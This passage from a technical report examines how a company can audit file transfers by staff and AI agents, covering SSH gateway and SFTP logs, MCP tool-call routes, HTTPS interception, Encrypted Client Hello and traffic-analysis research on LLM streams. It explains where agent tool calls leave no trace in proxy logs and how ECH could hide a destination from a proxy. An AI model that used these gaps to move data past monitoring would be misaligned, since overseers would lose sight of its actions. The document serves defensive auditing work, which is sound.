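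Using certificates requires a great deal of trust in whoever holds the authority's private key, because that key can create a login for any server that accepts the authority. In Cloudflare's design, Cloudflare holds the key. In Twingate's, the gateway can hold it, or the customer can put it in Vault, a separate program for storing secrets, which also logs each use. Twingate recommends Vault for serious use.

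The server's administrator, which for payroll.csv is the partner, has to agree to this arrangement. Cloudflare's *SSH with Access for Infrastructure* tells administrators to install the authority's key on the server and change the SSH server's settings. A company can do that on its own servers, but a partner may have good reasons to refuse, since it would be letting another company's supplier issue logins to its machine.

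Several clerks may share the account acme-payroll, so the earlier logs may not identify the individual clerk. Both products improve on this by recording the user's own identity. Cloudflare records the user's e-mail address as well as the account on the server. Twingate's gateway, however, logs in to every server under one account name set in its configuration, so the server's own log may show the same account for everybody.

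Neither identity distinguishes the clerk from an agent working on the clerk's computer. While the clerk is signed in, any SSH program on that computer can use Cloudflare's connection without a key. An optional setting makes the user confirm each connection with a YubiKey, a hardware device that can require a touch and a PIN. This key login works because the client signs *H*₁ and the proxy itself checks the signature. If the company requires a touch, an agent can't complete the login alone. But the touch shows only that somebody approved the connection, and the agent could then transfer any file over it.

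### Command logs without file names

Cloudflare's proxy has supported SFTP since August 2025 and decrypts the sessions, but its logs do not appear to cover what happens inside them. Cloudflare's *SSH Logs* lists every field in an exported entry, including the user's e-mail address, the account, the two network addresses and the start and end times. No field holds a file name, a file size or an SFTP operation.

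The "program type" field has five possible values: an interactive shell, a single command, X11, and forwarding in each direction. The list has no value for SFTP, a subsystem that SSH starts with a different kind of request. The field for captured data uses asciicast, a terminal recording format that stores text with timings so that a viewer can replay the session. Cloudflare's *SSH command logs* describes the version that customers download, which has the same program types and recording format.

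This inference rests only on what the two lists omit. Cloudflare could be storing SFTP operations in the captured data without describing them, but an auditor should not count on finding payroll.csv there. A customer could check by uploading a test file, decrypting the log and searching for the file's name.

Other ways of copying a file may leave more information in the log. Older versions of scp run a command on the server, and so does rsync, which synchronises folders. The log should capture those commands, with at least a destination path. Newer versions of OpenSSH's scp use SFTP by default, so an upgrade on the clerk's computer could reduce what the company's log records without anyone changing the gateway.

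Twingate's *SSH Session Recording for Compliance* says that every file transfer is logged, but for SFTP the log covers only the user, the server and the time, not the file's content. The company's overview also excludes file-transfer data from its recordings. One sensible reason is that copies of every file would make the logs enormous. The logs could still include each file's name and size, which would add perhaps a hundred bytes per transfer.

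| | Palo Alto Networks | Cloudflare | Twingate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login to the server | The user's password | Certificate, valid for three minutes | Short-lived certificate |
| Key the client sees | The firewall's | A substitute for each server | The gateway's, with a certificate |
| Port forwarding | Detected and blocked | Unavailable | Available; data not recorded |
| File name in the log | None documented | No field for it | None documented |

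The last two products were designed mainly for administrators who type commands on servers, and a terminal recording is enough to answer most questions about that work. An SFTP program sends binary messages and has no terminal to record. A gateway can therefore decrypt an entire payroll file without logging its name. Buyers should ask for a sample log entry from an SFTP upload before they accept the drawbacks of interception.

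### Encrypting the log to its owner's key

A log of decrypted sessions is sensitive because it may contain passwords, customer records and anything else that appeared on a screen. Cloudflare therefore encrypts log entries so that only the customer can read them. *Introducing SSH command logging*, by Aggarwal, Gomes and Johnson, describes this approach for an earlier version of the product.

The method is hybrid public key encryption, or HPKE. "Hybrid" refers to its combination of a public-key method, which lets a sender encrypt for someone without first agreeing on a secret, with ordinary symmetric encryption, which is much faster for large amounts of data. Wood, in *HPKE*, explains the main steps, which in this case are:

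1. The company creates a private key *y* and a public key *g*^*y*. It uploads the public key to Cloudflare and keeps the private key.
2. To encrypt a log entry, the proxy creates a fresh secret *x* and calculates *g*^*x*.
3. The proxy raises the company's public key to the power *x*, which gives the shared secret *g*^(*xy*).
4. It derives a symmetric key from the shared secret and encrypts the entry with that key.
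5. It stores *g*^*x* beside the encrypted entry, and has no further use for *x* or the symmetric key.
6. To read the entry, the company raises *g*^*x* to the power *y*. This gives the same shared secret, from which it derives the same key.

The arithmetic is the same as in the SSH key exchange, but the company does not have to be online when the proxy encrypts. Real systems usually do the equivalent calculation on elliptic curves.

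*Hybrid Public Key Encryption* (Barnes, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2026), a draft meant to replace the 2022 specification, divides encryption and decryption into named functions. Encap produces the shared secret and the value to store beside the message, and Decap recovers the secret with the private key. Seal encrypts a message and adds a check value, and Open decrypts it and reports an error if anyone has altered it.

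Someone who breaks into the stored logs therefore can't read the entries or edit them unnoticed. But HPKE's basic form does not identify the sender, so anyone who has the company's public key and can write to the log store could add a false entry that decrypts correctly. They could also delete an entry, and the rest would still decrypt without errors. To detect a deletion, the company would need a safeguard such as numbered entries or a second copy.

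Barnes and colleagues also say that HPKE does not aim to provide forward secrecy or hide the length of a message. Without forward secrecy, a thief who steals the company's private key *y* in 2028 can read every stored entry encrypted to it since 2026. SSH sessions don't have this weakness. The company has to keep *y* for as long as it wants to read its logs.

The larger limit is that the proxy reads the data before encrypting it. *Using HPKE to Encrypt Request Payloads*, by de Moura and Bluehs, describes the same order in another Cloudflare product, a firewall that logs suspicious web requests. The firewall examines the request, extracts the relevant parts and then encrypts them with the customer's public key. Cloudflare refuses to accept the private key, so it cannot decrypt what it has stored.

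Likewise, with SSH, payroll.csv passes through the proxy's memory unencrypted while the clerk uploads it. An attacker who controlled the proxy at that moment could copy the file, and so could Cloudflare if it changed the software or a court ordered it to. The customer's key protects the log afterwards but not the live session. Some details must also stay readable in storage, because an administrator can filter the sessions and choose one to download before decrypting anything.

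Cloudflare delivers the encrypted, downloadable logs on a "best effort" basis, so some may go missing. Customers on its Enterprise plan can get guaranteed delivery through Logpush, which sends the logs to storage of their choice but does not encrypt them with the customer's key. Cloudflare's *Export SSH command logs with Access for Infrastructure using Logpush* (2025) announced that option in January 2025. Enterprise customers therefore have to choose between the more complete log and the one that Cloudflare can't read in storage, or keep both and protect the Logpush copy themselves.

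An administrator can also switch off command logging by deleting the public key from Cloudflare's settings. The company should therefore keep a separate record of changes to those settings and prevent the people whose sessions it logs from changing them.

### Logs kept by the SFTP server

The partner's SFTP server decrypts the upload so that it can save the file. It can therefore log the account, the path, the number of bytes written and whether the write succeeded. This doesn't require intercepting the connection, substituting a host key or changing the clerk's login.

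OpenSSH includes an SFTP server called internal-sftp. By default it logs only errors, so the partner has to raise its log level to INFO, for example with this line in the SSH server's configuration:

```
Subsystem sftp internal-sftp -l INFO
```

The clerk's upload would then produce lines like these, with illustrative times and addresses:

```
15:10:22 session opened for local user acme-payroll from [198.51.100.7]
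15:10:22 open "/incoming/payroll.csv" flags WRITE,CREATE,TRUNCATE mode 0644
15:10:24 close "/incoming/payroll.csv" bytes read 0 written 2000000
15:10:24 session closed for local user acme-payroll from [198.51.100.7]
```

The server has already matched the handle to the file's name and added up the 62 writes, which a gateway would have to do itself. If the connection broke after 37 writes, the log would instead show a "forced close" with 1,212,416 bytes written. If the client uploaded under a temporary name, a "rename" line would give both names.

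An auditor should read both the "close" line and the line after it. OpenSSH writes the "close" line just before it closes the file. If a disk error occurs during closing, the "close" line would show 2,000,000 bytes written even though the upload failed, and the next line would show a failure status.

The address in these lines is the company's public IP address, which hundreds of computers may share. The company's proxy log shows that 10.0.4.17 opened a connection to the partner at the same time. Together, the two logs link one computer to one file, as long as the clocks agree and nobody else in the company connected to the partner in the same few seconds.

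Managed services keep similar records. AWS Transfer Family, Amazon's hosted file-transfer service, records the path when a client opens a file and the number of bytes received when the client closes it. It can send these logs to CloudWatch, Amazon's logging system. According to *SFTP Logs*, the competing service Files.com records the user, both network addresses, the path, the amount of data, the duration and the status for each action, and keeps the entries for 180 days. A company that audits its payroll once a year would need to export them before they expire. A managed service also reads the files it receives, so using one gives another organisation access to the salaries.

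The SFTP program produces the log lines above, and it records nothing if the clerk copies data through a remote shell instead. The partner can prevent this by forcing every login on the account to use internal-sftp and by disabling port forwarding. As with FTP, the log would not show a renamed file, or whether the clerk or an agent had used the account.

The company's main difficulty is that the partner owns the log. The company can ask for a copy, or require one in the contract, but the partner's administrators could edit the lines before sending them. The lines carry no signature that would let the company prove their origin to anyone else. An employee who sends payroll.csv to a private server will not supply that server's log.

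The company can get its own copy of the evidence by reversing the transfer. It sets up its own SFTP server, the clerk places payroll.csv there, and the partner logs in to collect it. The company's server then records both the clerk's upload and a later line such as this one:

```
09:02:41 close "/outgoing/payroll.csv" bytes read 2000000 written 0
```

This line shows that the server read out the whole file for the partner's account, though the partner's disk might still have failed to save it. The company can protect this log by having the server send each entry to a separate machine. If staff reach the server through a gateway such as Cloudflare's, the gateway can record who connected and the server can record the file's name. The company could then block outgoing SSH for everyone else, since nobody would need it to send the payroll.

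## An agent's tool calls on the network

If the clerk asks an AI agent to send payroll.csv, the agent can do it in four ways. It can run the sftp program as a shell command, call an MCP server on the clerk's computer, call an MCP server elsewhere over HTTPS, or use a tool that the model provider runs on its own machines. Each route creates different connections, and the connection that delivers the file to the partner doesn't always start inside the company's network.

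### The connection to the model

Unless the model runs on the clerk's own computer, every route involves an HTTPS connection to the service that runs it. This connection carries the tool call and its result as text, but the file usually travels over a separate connection.

An ordinary forward proxy relays the model connection without decrypting it and writes an entry like this illustrative one:

```
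time=2026-12-01T15:20:03Z client=10.0.4.17
request="CONNECT api.model.example:443" status=200
bytes_sent=61240 duration=14.8s
```

An agent correcting the spelling in a letter could have produced the same entry. The host name may not identify the model provider either. Canale and Soulis describe aggregators, which resell models from many providers through one service, and relays, which offer a provider's service under an arbitrary domain name. In most agents, a user can switch between these by changing one environment variable. A model running on the clerk's computer creates no external traffic.

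### Running sftp in a shell

Many agents have a tool that runs shell commands. The model might reply with this call:

```
{
  "name": "run_shell",
  "arguments": {
    "command": "echo 'put payroll.csv /incoming/' |
      sftp -b - acme-payroll@files.partner.example"
  }
}
```

The `-b` option makes sftp read its commands from a script instead of the keyboard. It then opens an ordinary SSH session with the partner. The proxy logs a tunnel to the model provider on port 443 and another to files.partner.example on port 22, with about 2 MB sent. The port 22 entry has the same form as the one for the clerk's own upload. The model connection a few seconds earlier suggests an agent was involved, but the clerk could have been using a chatbot at the time.

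The upload appears in the proxy's log only if sftp goes through the proxy. OpenSSH's sftp ignores the proxy settings that many web programs use, so someone has to name the proxy in the SSH configuration. Otherwise sftp tries to connect to the partner directly. If the firewall allows the connection, its log may hold the network's only record of it.

### Calling an MCP server on the clerk's computer

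MCP has two standard ways of carrying messages, which its specification calls transports. Local servers commonly use stdio, short for standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. Under the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the agent program starts the server as a subprocess, writes requests to its input and reads replies from its output. Each message is a single line of JSON. The upload request might look like this, with line breaks added and some required metadata left out:

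```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "upload_file", "arguments": {
   "path": "/home/clerk/payroll.csv",
   "destination": "sftp://files.partner.example/incoming/"}}}
```

The proxy can't record this request, even though it isn't encrypted, because the request passes between two programs on the same computer and never becomes network traffic.

The proxy can record only the connections that the server opens afterwards. If the server uploads the file by SFTP, the proxy logs the usual port 22 entry. If the server instead copies payroll.csv into a folder that a cloud-storage program synchronises, the file leaves the company some minutes later over that program's connection. The proxy then records the storage service but not the partner.

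### Calling an MCP server over HTTPS

The other standard transport is for servers that run independently, usually on another machine. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the client to send every message as a separate HTTP POST request to a single web address. The message means the same as it would over stdio, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026). Shortened, the request might be:

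```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: tools.vendor.example
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: upload_file
Authorization: Bearer ********

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "upload_file", "arguments": {
   "filename": "payroll.csv", "size": 2000000,
   "destination": "sftp://files.partner.example/incoming/"}}}
```

The headers repeat the method and the tool's name, but they travel inside the TLS encryption along with everything else.

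The remote server can't open payroll.csv on the clerk's disk. The model could write the file's contents into the tool call's arguments, but it would have to reproduce two million characters. A more practical tool replies with a temporary web address, and the agent program uploads the file there. The server then sends the file to the partner from its own network.

If the temporary address is on the same host, the company's proxy logs about 2 MB going to tools.vendor.example. It has no entry for files.partner.example, whereas the partner's name did appear in the log of the clerk's SFTP upload.

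### Using a tool that the model provider runs

Some model providers also run tools on their own servers, for example to execute code or fetch web pages. If one of these tools can make outgoing connections, the provider's server can send payroll.csv to the partner, so the clerk's computer needs to connect only to the provider.

The file still has to reach the provider. If the clerk attaches it to the request, the proxy logs about 2 MB going to api.model.example, just as it would if the clerk had only asked for a summary of the file. If the provider's tool has access to the company's cloud storage, it can fetch the file directly, and the proxy logs only a few kilobytes of conversation.

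Sometimes the whole agent runs on a remote machine. Canale and Soulis give the example of GitHub's cloud coding agent, which edits files and runs tests there and leaves no trace on the user's laptop.

The table lists what an ordinary proxy would log if it relayed all of the company's outgoing traffic:

| How the agent sends the file | Connections through the company's proxy | Is the partner in the proxy's log? |
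|---|---|---|
| sftp in a shell | Model provider; partner on port 22 | Yes |
| Local MCP server | Model provider; any connection the server opens | Only if the server contacts the partner directly |
| Remote MCP server | Model provider; MCP server | No |
| Tool run by the model provider | Model provider | No |

### How a proxy intercepts HTTPS

A relaying proxy can no more read the agent's HTTPS connections than it can read SFTP. But a company can usually open HTTPS more easily, because of the way TLS clients check a server's identity. The server presents a certificate, which links its name to a public key, and the client checks that an authority in its trust store has signed the certificate. A trust store is a list of certificate authorities that a program or operating system accepts. The company creates its own authority, adds it to the trust stores of its computers and keeps the authority's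 private key on the proxy. The proxy can then intercept the model connection as follows:

1. The agent program asks the proxy to connect to api.model.example on port 443.
2. The proxy opens its own TLS session with the real server and checks the server's certificate.
3. The proxy creates a substitute certificate for api.model.example, containing a public key of its own, and signs it with the company's authority.
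4. The agent program finds that authority in its trust store, accepts the certificate and completes a TLS session with the proxy.
5. The proxy decrypts each request and reply, logs what it needs, and encrypts the data again for the other side.

*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) says that users are unlikely to notice interception unless they inspect the certificate by hand.

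With HTTPS, adding a proxy's certificate authority to the client's list of trusted authorities lets the proxy create a certificate that the client will accept for almost any website. SSH clients don't normally use a shared list of trusted authorities.

Logins are also easier to relay. An agent usually identifies itself to a web service with an API key or token, a string of characters inside the request. The string is not normally tied to a particular TLS session, so the proxy can pass it on, just as an SSH gateway can pass on a password. An intruder on the proxy could also copy the string and use it elsewhere.

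When an agent uploads the file with sftp, opening the model connection gives the company the file name while the SFTP session stays encrypted. A proxy that understood the provider's message format could write this entry:

```
time=2026-12-01T15:20:09Z client=10.0.4.17
host=api.model.example tool=run_shell
command="echo 'put payroll.csv /incoming/' |
  sftp -b - acme-payroll@files.partner.example"
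result="exit code 0"
```

The entry includes the result because the agent program has to report it to the model. An exit code of 0 means that sftp reported no error. A relaying proxy can't learn this from the SSH connection. But if the model runs a script already on the computer, such as `./monthly_upload.sh`, the call may contain neither the file name nor the destination.

For a remote MCP server, the proxy can read the tool's name, the file name and the destination in a single request. The server may respond with a stream of progress messages before the final result, so the proxy has to keep reading until the end. If the agent program closes the stream early, the server must treat that as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical. By then the server may already have sent some or all of the file, and the proxy's log would not show how much.

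### Where interception doesn't work

Some programs use their own trust store instead of the operating system's. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, trusts both the operating system's store and a built-in list by default, so it works with a company's proxy once the company's certificate authority is in the system store. Copies that run on older versions of Node.js, the software that executes them, can't read the system store. According to Anthropic, these copies trust only the built-in list and any certificates named in the NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS setting.

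Craft, a software company with its own agent program, says that if nobody has changed that setting, the agent's own requests and its connections to MCP servers fail behind an intercepting proxy, although the same connections work on a personal network. Web pages still load in the program's browser window because it uses the system's trust store. A clerk who discovers this might move the laptop to a phone's hotspot, and the company would then lose even the basic log entry.

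Another obstacle is certificate pinning, in which a program accepts only particular keys or authorities for a given server. Durumeric and colleagues point out that Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not enforce pins against an authority that an administrator had installed, so pinning did not stop company proxies from intercepting those browsers' traffic. Other applications can be stricter. *TLS Inspection with a Forward Proxy*, a practitioner's guide, says that pinned applications fail and that a company needs a list of sites and programs to exempt. It also recommends exempting banking, health and legal sites. A payroll file may well go to a bank, and under that exemption the proxy would log the upload as an ordinary tunnel.

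Mutual TLS fails through an intercepting proxy for much the same reason as SSH key logins. In mutual TLS, the client also has a certificate and signs a record of the handshake with its private key. The proxy has separate handshakes with the client and the server, so the client's signature isn't valid for the server's session. To log in to the server, the proxy would need the client's private key or a certificate of its own that the server accepts. Agents can already use mutual TLS. For example, Anthropic documents settings that give Claude Code a client certificate and key.

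A proxy may also have trouble with QUIC, a newer transport that carries some HTTPS traffic over UDP instead of TCP. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026) describes a tool that has to read web requests and responses. Its proxy runs on the user's computer because a proxy elsewhere in the network would receive only encrypted packets. A company can usually avoid the problem by blocking QUIC at its firewall, since most clients then fall back to TCP.

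Interception also can't capture traffic from computers the company doesn't manage, or from laptops that bypass the proxy. A company can require its laptops to send all traffic through its network or a cloud proxy, but this doesn't cover connections that start on a tool vendor's or model provider's servers.

### Security weaknesses in interception products

An intercepting proxy checks certificates on behalf of every program behind it. The agent receives only the proxy's substitute certificate, so it cannot tell whether the proxy checked the real one properly.

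Early studies found that many products did this badly. Durumeric and colleagues looked for interception in nearly eight billion TLS handshakes by checking whether each one matched the browser named in the web request. They found it in 4.0% of connections to Firefox's update servers, 6.2% of those to a group of shopping sites and 10.9% of US connections to Cloudflare. When a network device intercepted the connection, it reduced security in 62% of cases and left severe vulnerabilities in 58%. The team tested the products in early 2016, so these figures are weak evidence about today's proxies. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* cited them in 2026 as evidence of how common interception is, perhaps because nobody has repeated the measurement on that scale.

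Waked, Mannan and Youssef (2018), in *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances*, tested thirteen products with their default settings. Four did not check servers' certificates at all, so an attacker between the product and a website could impersonate the site without triggering a warning on the user's computer. Three products used pre-generated private keys. An attacker could install a copy of one, extract its key and use it to impersonate websites to another customer's staff.

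The faults in later tests are less basic. In 2022, Berbecaru, Sisinni and Simone tested four products with 49 malformed or unusual certificate configurations (*On the Evaluation of X.509 Certificate Processing in Transport Layer Security Interceptors*, 2024). The two proxies among them, Squid and Mitmproxy, both rejected certificates from unknown authorities and certificates that weren't yet valid.

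Revoked certificates were the main weakness. An issuer revokes a certificate when, for example, someone has stolen its private key. Squid, Mitmproxy and Kaspersky's antivirus program accepted every revoked certificate in the tests. ESET's antivirus blocked them when the test server ran one kind of web server software but not another. Berbecaru and colleagues tested different products from Waked and colleagues, so the two studies don't measure how much any one product improved.

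Berbecaru and colleagues also warn that a company's certificate authority can stay in its computers' trust stores after the company stops using its proxy. The authority's certificate may be valid for around ten years, and anyone who obtained the old private key during that time could impersonate websites to those computers.

Proxies also have to keep up with changes in TLS. According to *Hybrid PQC support in proxy mode SSL deep inspection*, Fortinet's firewalls used to replace key exchanges designed to resist quantum computers with older methods when they intercepted a connection, but now support the newer exchanges. With an older firewall version, an eavesdropper could store traffic between the firewall and the model provider and perhaps decrypt it years later, even if the agent and the provider both supported the stronger method.

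A US government alert, CISA's *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, advises companies that need interception to make sure their products check certificates correctly. A company can do a basic test by using its proxy to visit a site with a deliberately invalid certificate.

A more recent study, *Inside Certificate Chains Beyond Public Issuers* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also found interception in a year of traffic from a university network, ending in August 2021. It identified 80 organisations and products that issued substitute certificates, and 42.75 million connections that used them. The researchers did not try to find every case or test how secure the connections were.

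### What Encrypted Client Hello hides

A company that doesn't intercept TLS can still usually see the name of the server a client connects to. The client sends it in plain text in its first message, the ClientHello, so that a machine hosting several websites can present the right certificate. The monitor that Dong and colleagues used recorded this name and the server's certificate. TLS 1.3, the current version, encrypts the certificate, and a new extension can also encrypt the name.

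*TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), published as an internet standard in March 2026, defines this extension, known as ECH. ECH uses HPKE, the encryption method Cloudflare uses for its SSH logs. Suppose the model provider's website uses a content-delivery network, a company that carries traffic for many websites. The delivery network publishes a public key, which clients can obtain through DNS, the system that translates host names into addresses. The client prepares two versions of its ClientHello. It encrypts the inner version, which names api.model.example, with the public key. The outer version gives a shared public name, such as cdn.example, and carries the encrypted inner version. The delivery network decrypts the inner version and directs the connection to the right site.

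A device on the path can detect that the client contacted the delivery network, but not which of the network's websites the client requested. It can record the IP address, the time and the number of bytes. If the client looked up the site with unencrypted DNS, the device may be able to read the site's name in the lookup.

ECH mainly affects firewalls and transparent proxies, which receive no CONNECT request. A forward proxy that the agent is set up to use can still log the hostname, because the agent names api.model.example in its CONNECT request before TLS begins.

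A program could still use ECH to hide its real destination from a forward proxy. It could request a connection through the proxy to a permitted site on the delivery network, then put the name of a different site on the same network in the encrypted ClientHello. Without ECH, the proxy could compare the two names and block the connection if they didn't match.

Rescorla and colleagues mention that companies that depend on seeing the server's name can turn ECH off on the computers they manage or intercept the connections. An intercepting proxy that doesn't support ECH answers with a certificate for the public name, cdn.example. The client can retry without ECH only if it trusts the company's certificate authority for that name, so a device it doesn't trust can't disable ECH this way.

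### How agent traffic differs from SFTP

On a company-managed computer, an agent's HTTPS traffic is often easier to decrypt than an SFTP session. It is also easier to log usefully, because a tool call can contain the file name and the destination in one message.

The other difference is that a tool call may not create a connection that the perimeter can inspect. The proxy logs the partner's host name and the amount of data for every SFTP upload that passes through it, even if it can read little else. A call to a local MCP server leaves no entry of its own, and a tool on the model provider's servers can send the file without any connection between the company and the partner. An auditor who searched the proxy's log for files.partner.example would then find nothing, and might wrongly conclude that payroll.csv had never been sent.

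A list of permitted destinations has the same gap. Even if the company blocked every outgoing connection except the one to api.model.example, a tool on the provider's servers could still send the file to any destination the provider allowed.

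## What packet sizes and timing reveal

An ordinary proxy log summarizes the traffic on each connection as a byte count and a duration. A sensor at the network edge could record the size, direction and arrival time of every packet without decrypting anything. Researchers have used such records to narrow down passwords, guess the topics of chatbot conversations and identify which AI agent someone is using. A company might hope to use this technique, called traffic analysis, to fill the gaps in its audit trail.

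It works because encryption hides the content of a message but usually not its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relationship for modern TLS encryption:

```
size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C
```

Encryption adds a small, constant number of bytes, so ten extra bytes of text produce ten extra bytes of ciphertext. Encrypted Client Hello can hide a server's name but doesn't change this.

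### File transfers and typing over SSH

A sensor can easily distinguish the clerk's SFTP upload from typing in a remote shell, because the upload consists mostly of large outgoing packets, while typing produces tiny packets at irregular intervals.

The sensor may also be able to count the files. An SFTP client can't write to a file until the server replies with a handle, so a client that uploads files one after another pauses briefly before each. The size of the OPEN message roughly indicates the length of the file's path. But payroll.csv and clients.csv are both 11 characters long, so the message size doesn't distinguish a payroll file from a customer list.

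The best-known attack on SSH traffic targets typing. *Timing Analysis of Keystrokes and Timing Attacks on SSH* (Song, Wagner and Tian, 2001) pointed out that SSH sent each keystroke in its own packet as soon as the user pressed the key. A user who typed `su`, a command for switching to another account, sent three 20-byte packets, for "s", "u" and Return. The server echoed the two letters and sent a 28-byte packet containing the password prompt. It didn't echo the password the user typed next, so an eavesdropper could pick out those packets and count them to learn the password's length.

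The gaps between packets revealed more. Song and colleagues timed 142 pairs of keys and found that people typed a pair faster with two hands than with one. On average, the timing provided about one bit of information per pair, enough to halve the number of possibilities. Their program, Herbivore, used this to search for random passwords of seven or eight characters 50 times faster.

Ylonen and Lonvick later advised developers to use SSH's padding and dummy messages against such attacks. Since version 9.5, released in 2023, OpenSSH's client has sent typed characters at fixed intervals and added fake keystrokes by default.

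Keystroke timing wouldn't show whether the clerk or an agent uploaded payroll.csv, even without these defences. An SFTP client reads the clerk's typing locally and sends only the resulting SFTP messages, so an agent running the same client produces much the same traffic.

### How streamed replies leak word lengths

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Many services send each token as soon as the model produces it, so that the user can start reading. Suppose a model replies "The upload succeeded." and the service adds 200 bytes of fixed overhead to each message:

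| Token | Characters, including any space | Size on the network |
|---|---|---|
| The | 3 | 203 |
| upload | 7 | 207 |
| succeeded | 10 | 210 |
| . | 1 | 201 |

An observer who knows the overhead can subtract it and recover the lengths 3, 7, 10 and 1. Some services instead repeated the whole reply so far in every message, so the observer could subtract each message's size from that of the next.

Any sequence of lengths fits many sentences. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) calculated that a sentence with two unknown nouns, one of four letters and one of five, had at least 795,600 grammatical solutions. To choose among the possibilities, they trained language models to translate lengths into English. One model guessed the first segment of a reply, roughly a sentence, and a second guessed each later segment, using the previous guess as context. The models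 were trained on GPT-4's replies, so they also learned its stock phrases.

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 GPT-4 replies. For the opening segment of each reply, they reported accurately reconstructing the text in 27% of cases and inferring the topic in 53%. For whole replies, the rates were 8.8% and 38%. When the team tried topics unlike those in the training data, the topic rate for opening segments fell from 53% to 28%.

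Even a successful guess could be useless to an auditor. The researchers counted a topic as inferred if software rated the guess close enough in meaning to the original, using a threshold that they checked with 100 survey participants. One successful guess said that alcohol could harm sleep patterns, when the original said liver function. A similar mistake in guessing a tool call could give the name of another file instead of payroll.csv. The method also relies on text arriving in small pieces, so it can't recover a prompt that the user's computer sends as a single message.

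### Identifying topics, agents and models

Later researchers mostly gave up on recovering the words and trained classifiers to sort traffic into categories. Several measures describe how well a classifier does:

- Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.
- Recall is the share of the real cases that it flags.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a low value of either pulls it down. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all categories.
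- Balanced accuracy is the average recall across all categories, so a common category counts no more than a rare one.

McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tested whether an eavesdropper could identify conversations about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They asked each of 28 models 100 versions of a question about it, 100 times each, and mixed in up to 11,716 unrelated questions. Their classifiers used only packet sizes and timing. Their reported score summarises precision across all levels of recall, and 100% means perfect separation. The best classifier's score for each model ranged from 71.2% for Amazon's Nova Lite to 100% for Mistral Large.

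They also estimated how well an eavesdropper would do if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision at up to 20% recall, meaning the eavesdropper would catch up to a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

McDonald and Bar Or warn that these figures are extrapolations, and a small change in their test results can shift them a lot. For OpenAI's o1-mini, projected precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when recall rises from 20% to 50%. If the test included about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total, a single false alarm would produce that drop. A test of that size can't distinguish a false-alarm rate of one in 5,000 from one in 50,000. At 20% recall, precision would be about 9% with the first rate and about 50% with the second.

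*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to the company's problem. It presents AgentPrint, a system designed to identify which agent a user is talking to. Agents leave more varied traffic patterns than plain chatbots because they use tools. For example, an agent that draws diagrams first sends a text description and then pauses while it waits for an outside service.

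AgentPrint divides traffic into short time slices, counts the packets and bytes in each, and passes the counts to a neural network. It identified 50 agents with a macro-F1 of 0.866 and five broad kinds of behaviour with a macro-F1 of 0.924. When the test included agents outside the training set, the median F1 stayed above 0.80.

Zhang and colleagues wrote their prompts to trigger each agent's main function, because an e-mail agent answering a casual health question produces generic traffic. A clerk's everyday requests may therefore be harder to classify.

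*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) has the highest headline figure, 97.7% balanced accuracy in identifying which of ten models produced the traffic. Random guessing would score 10%. The researchers sent 60 prompts to each model 100 times. The most useful clues were bursts, or runs of consecutive packets in the same direction. In one test, bursts alone gave 94.2% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for all features together.

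The researchers ran small, downloadable models on their own server, and the classifier only had to choose among models it had been trained on. They also assumed that the observer could tell where each interaction started and ended, which is harder on a company network, where a program may send several requests over one connection. Accuracy was still 92.2% with 20 models, but rewording the prompts reduced it from 93.2% to 69.5%.

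Pouryousef and colleagues also tried to identify which of ten kinds of work, such as coding or contract analysis, a team of agents was doing. The best accuracy was 90.7%. Using traffic from only one agent in the team, accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the agents were organised. A classifier trained on one way of organising the agents was only 52% accurate on the other.

The categories are much less specific than an audit entry. The category "contract analysis" doesn't identify the contract, and none of these researchers tried to recover the arguments of a tool call.

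### Padding and batching

After Weiss and colleagues disclosed their attack, Cloudflare began adding random-length text to each streamed message from its AI service. According to McDonald and Bar Or, OpenAI and Microsoft adopted similar padding after the Whisper Leak research. The padding hides each token's length but not the timing, and it uses extra bandwidth.

Providers can also batch several tokens into each message. An observer then sees fewer sizes and times, but the text reaches the user in bursts. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already batching tokens, probably to send fewer network messages. A third defence is to inject dummy packets at random intervals, which doesn't delay the text but typically doubles or triples the traffic.

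McDonald and Bar Or measured all three on versions of GPT-4o mini, a model that the defences protected less well than most:

| Defence | Classifier's score without it | Score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data per message |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Less fluid text |
| Dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

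They judged that padding probably reduced the practical risk to an acceptable level, at least against current attacks. Batching worked much better on most of the other models they tried. Batching also makes the wording harder to recover. In an early version of their paper, Weiss and colleagues inferred the topic of only 17.7% of opening segments from OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs, compared with 38% from the ChatGPT website at quiet times.

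Sending the complete reply at once is the strongest option. It hides the token lengths but not the total length, and the user has to wait for the whole answer.

These defences hinder the company's sensor as well as criminals. A detector could get worse after a provider changes its padding or updates a model. Pouryousef and colleagues could tell a model apart from a further-trained version of it, which suggests that an update alone can change the traffic pattern.

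### When only 1% of connections come from agents

Suppose the company trains a classifier to separate agents' connections from all others. It flags 95% of the agents' connections and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, so its balanced accuracy is 96.5%, the average of 95% and 98%. The company applies it to 100,000 connections, of which 1% come from agents:

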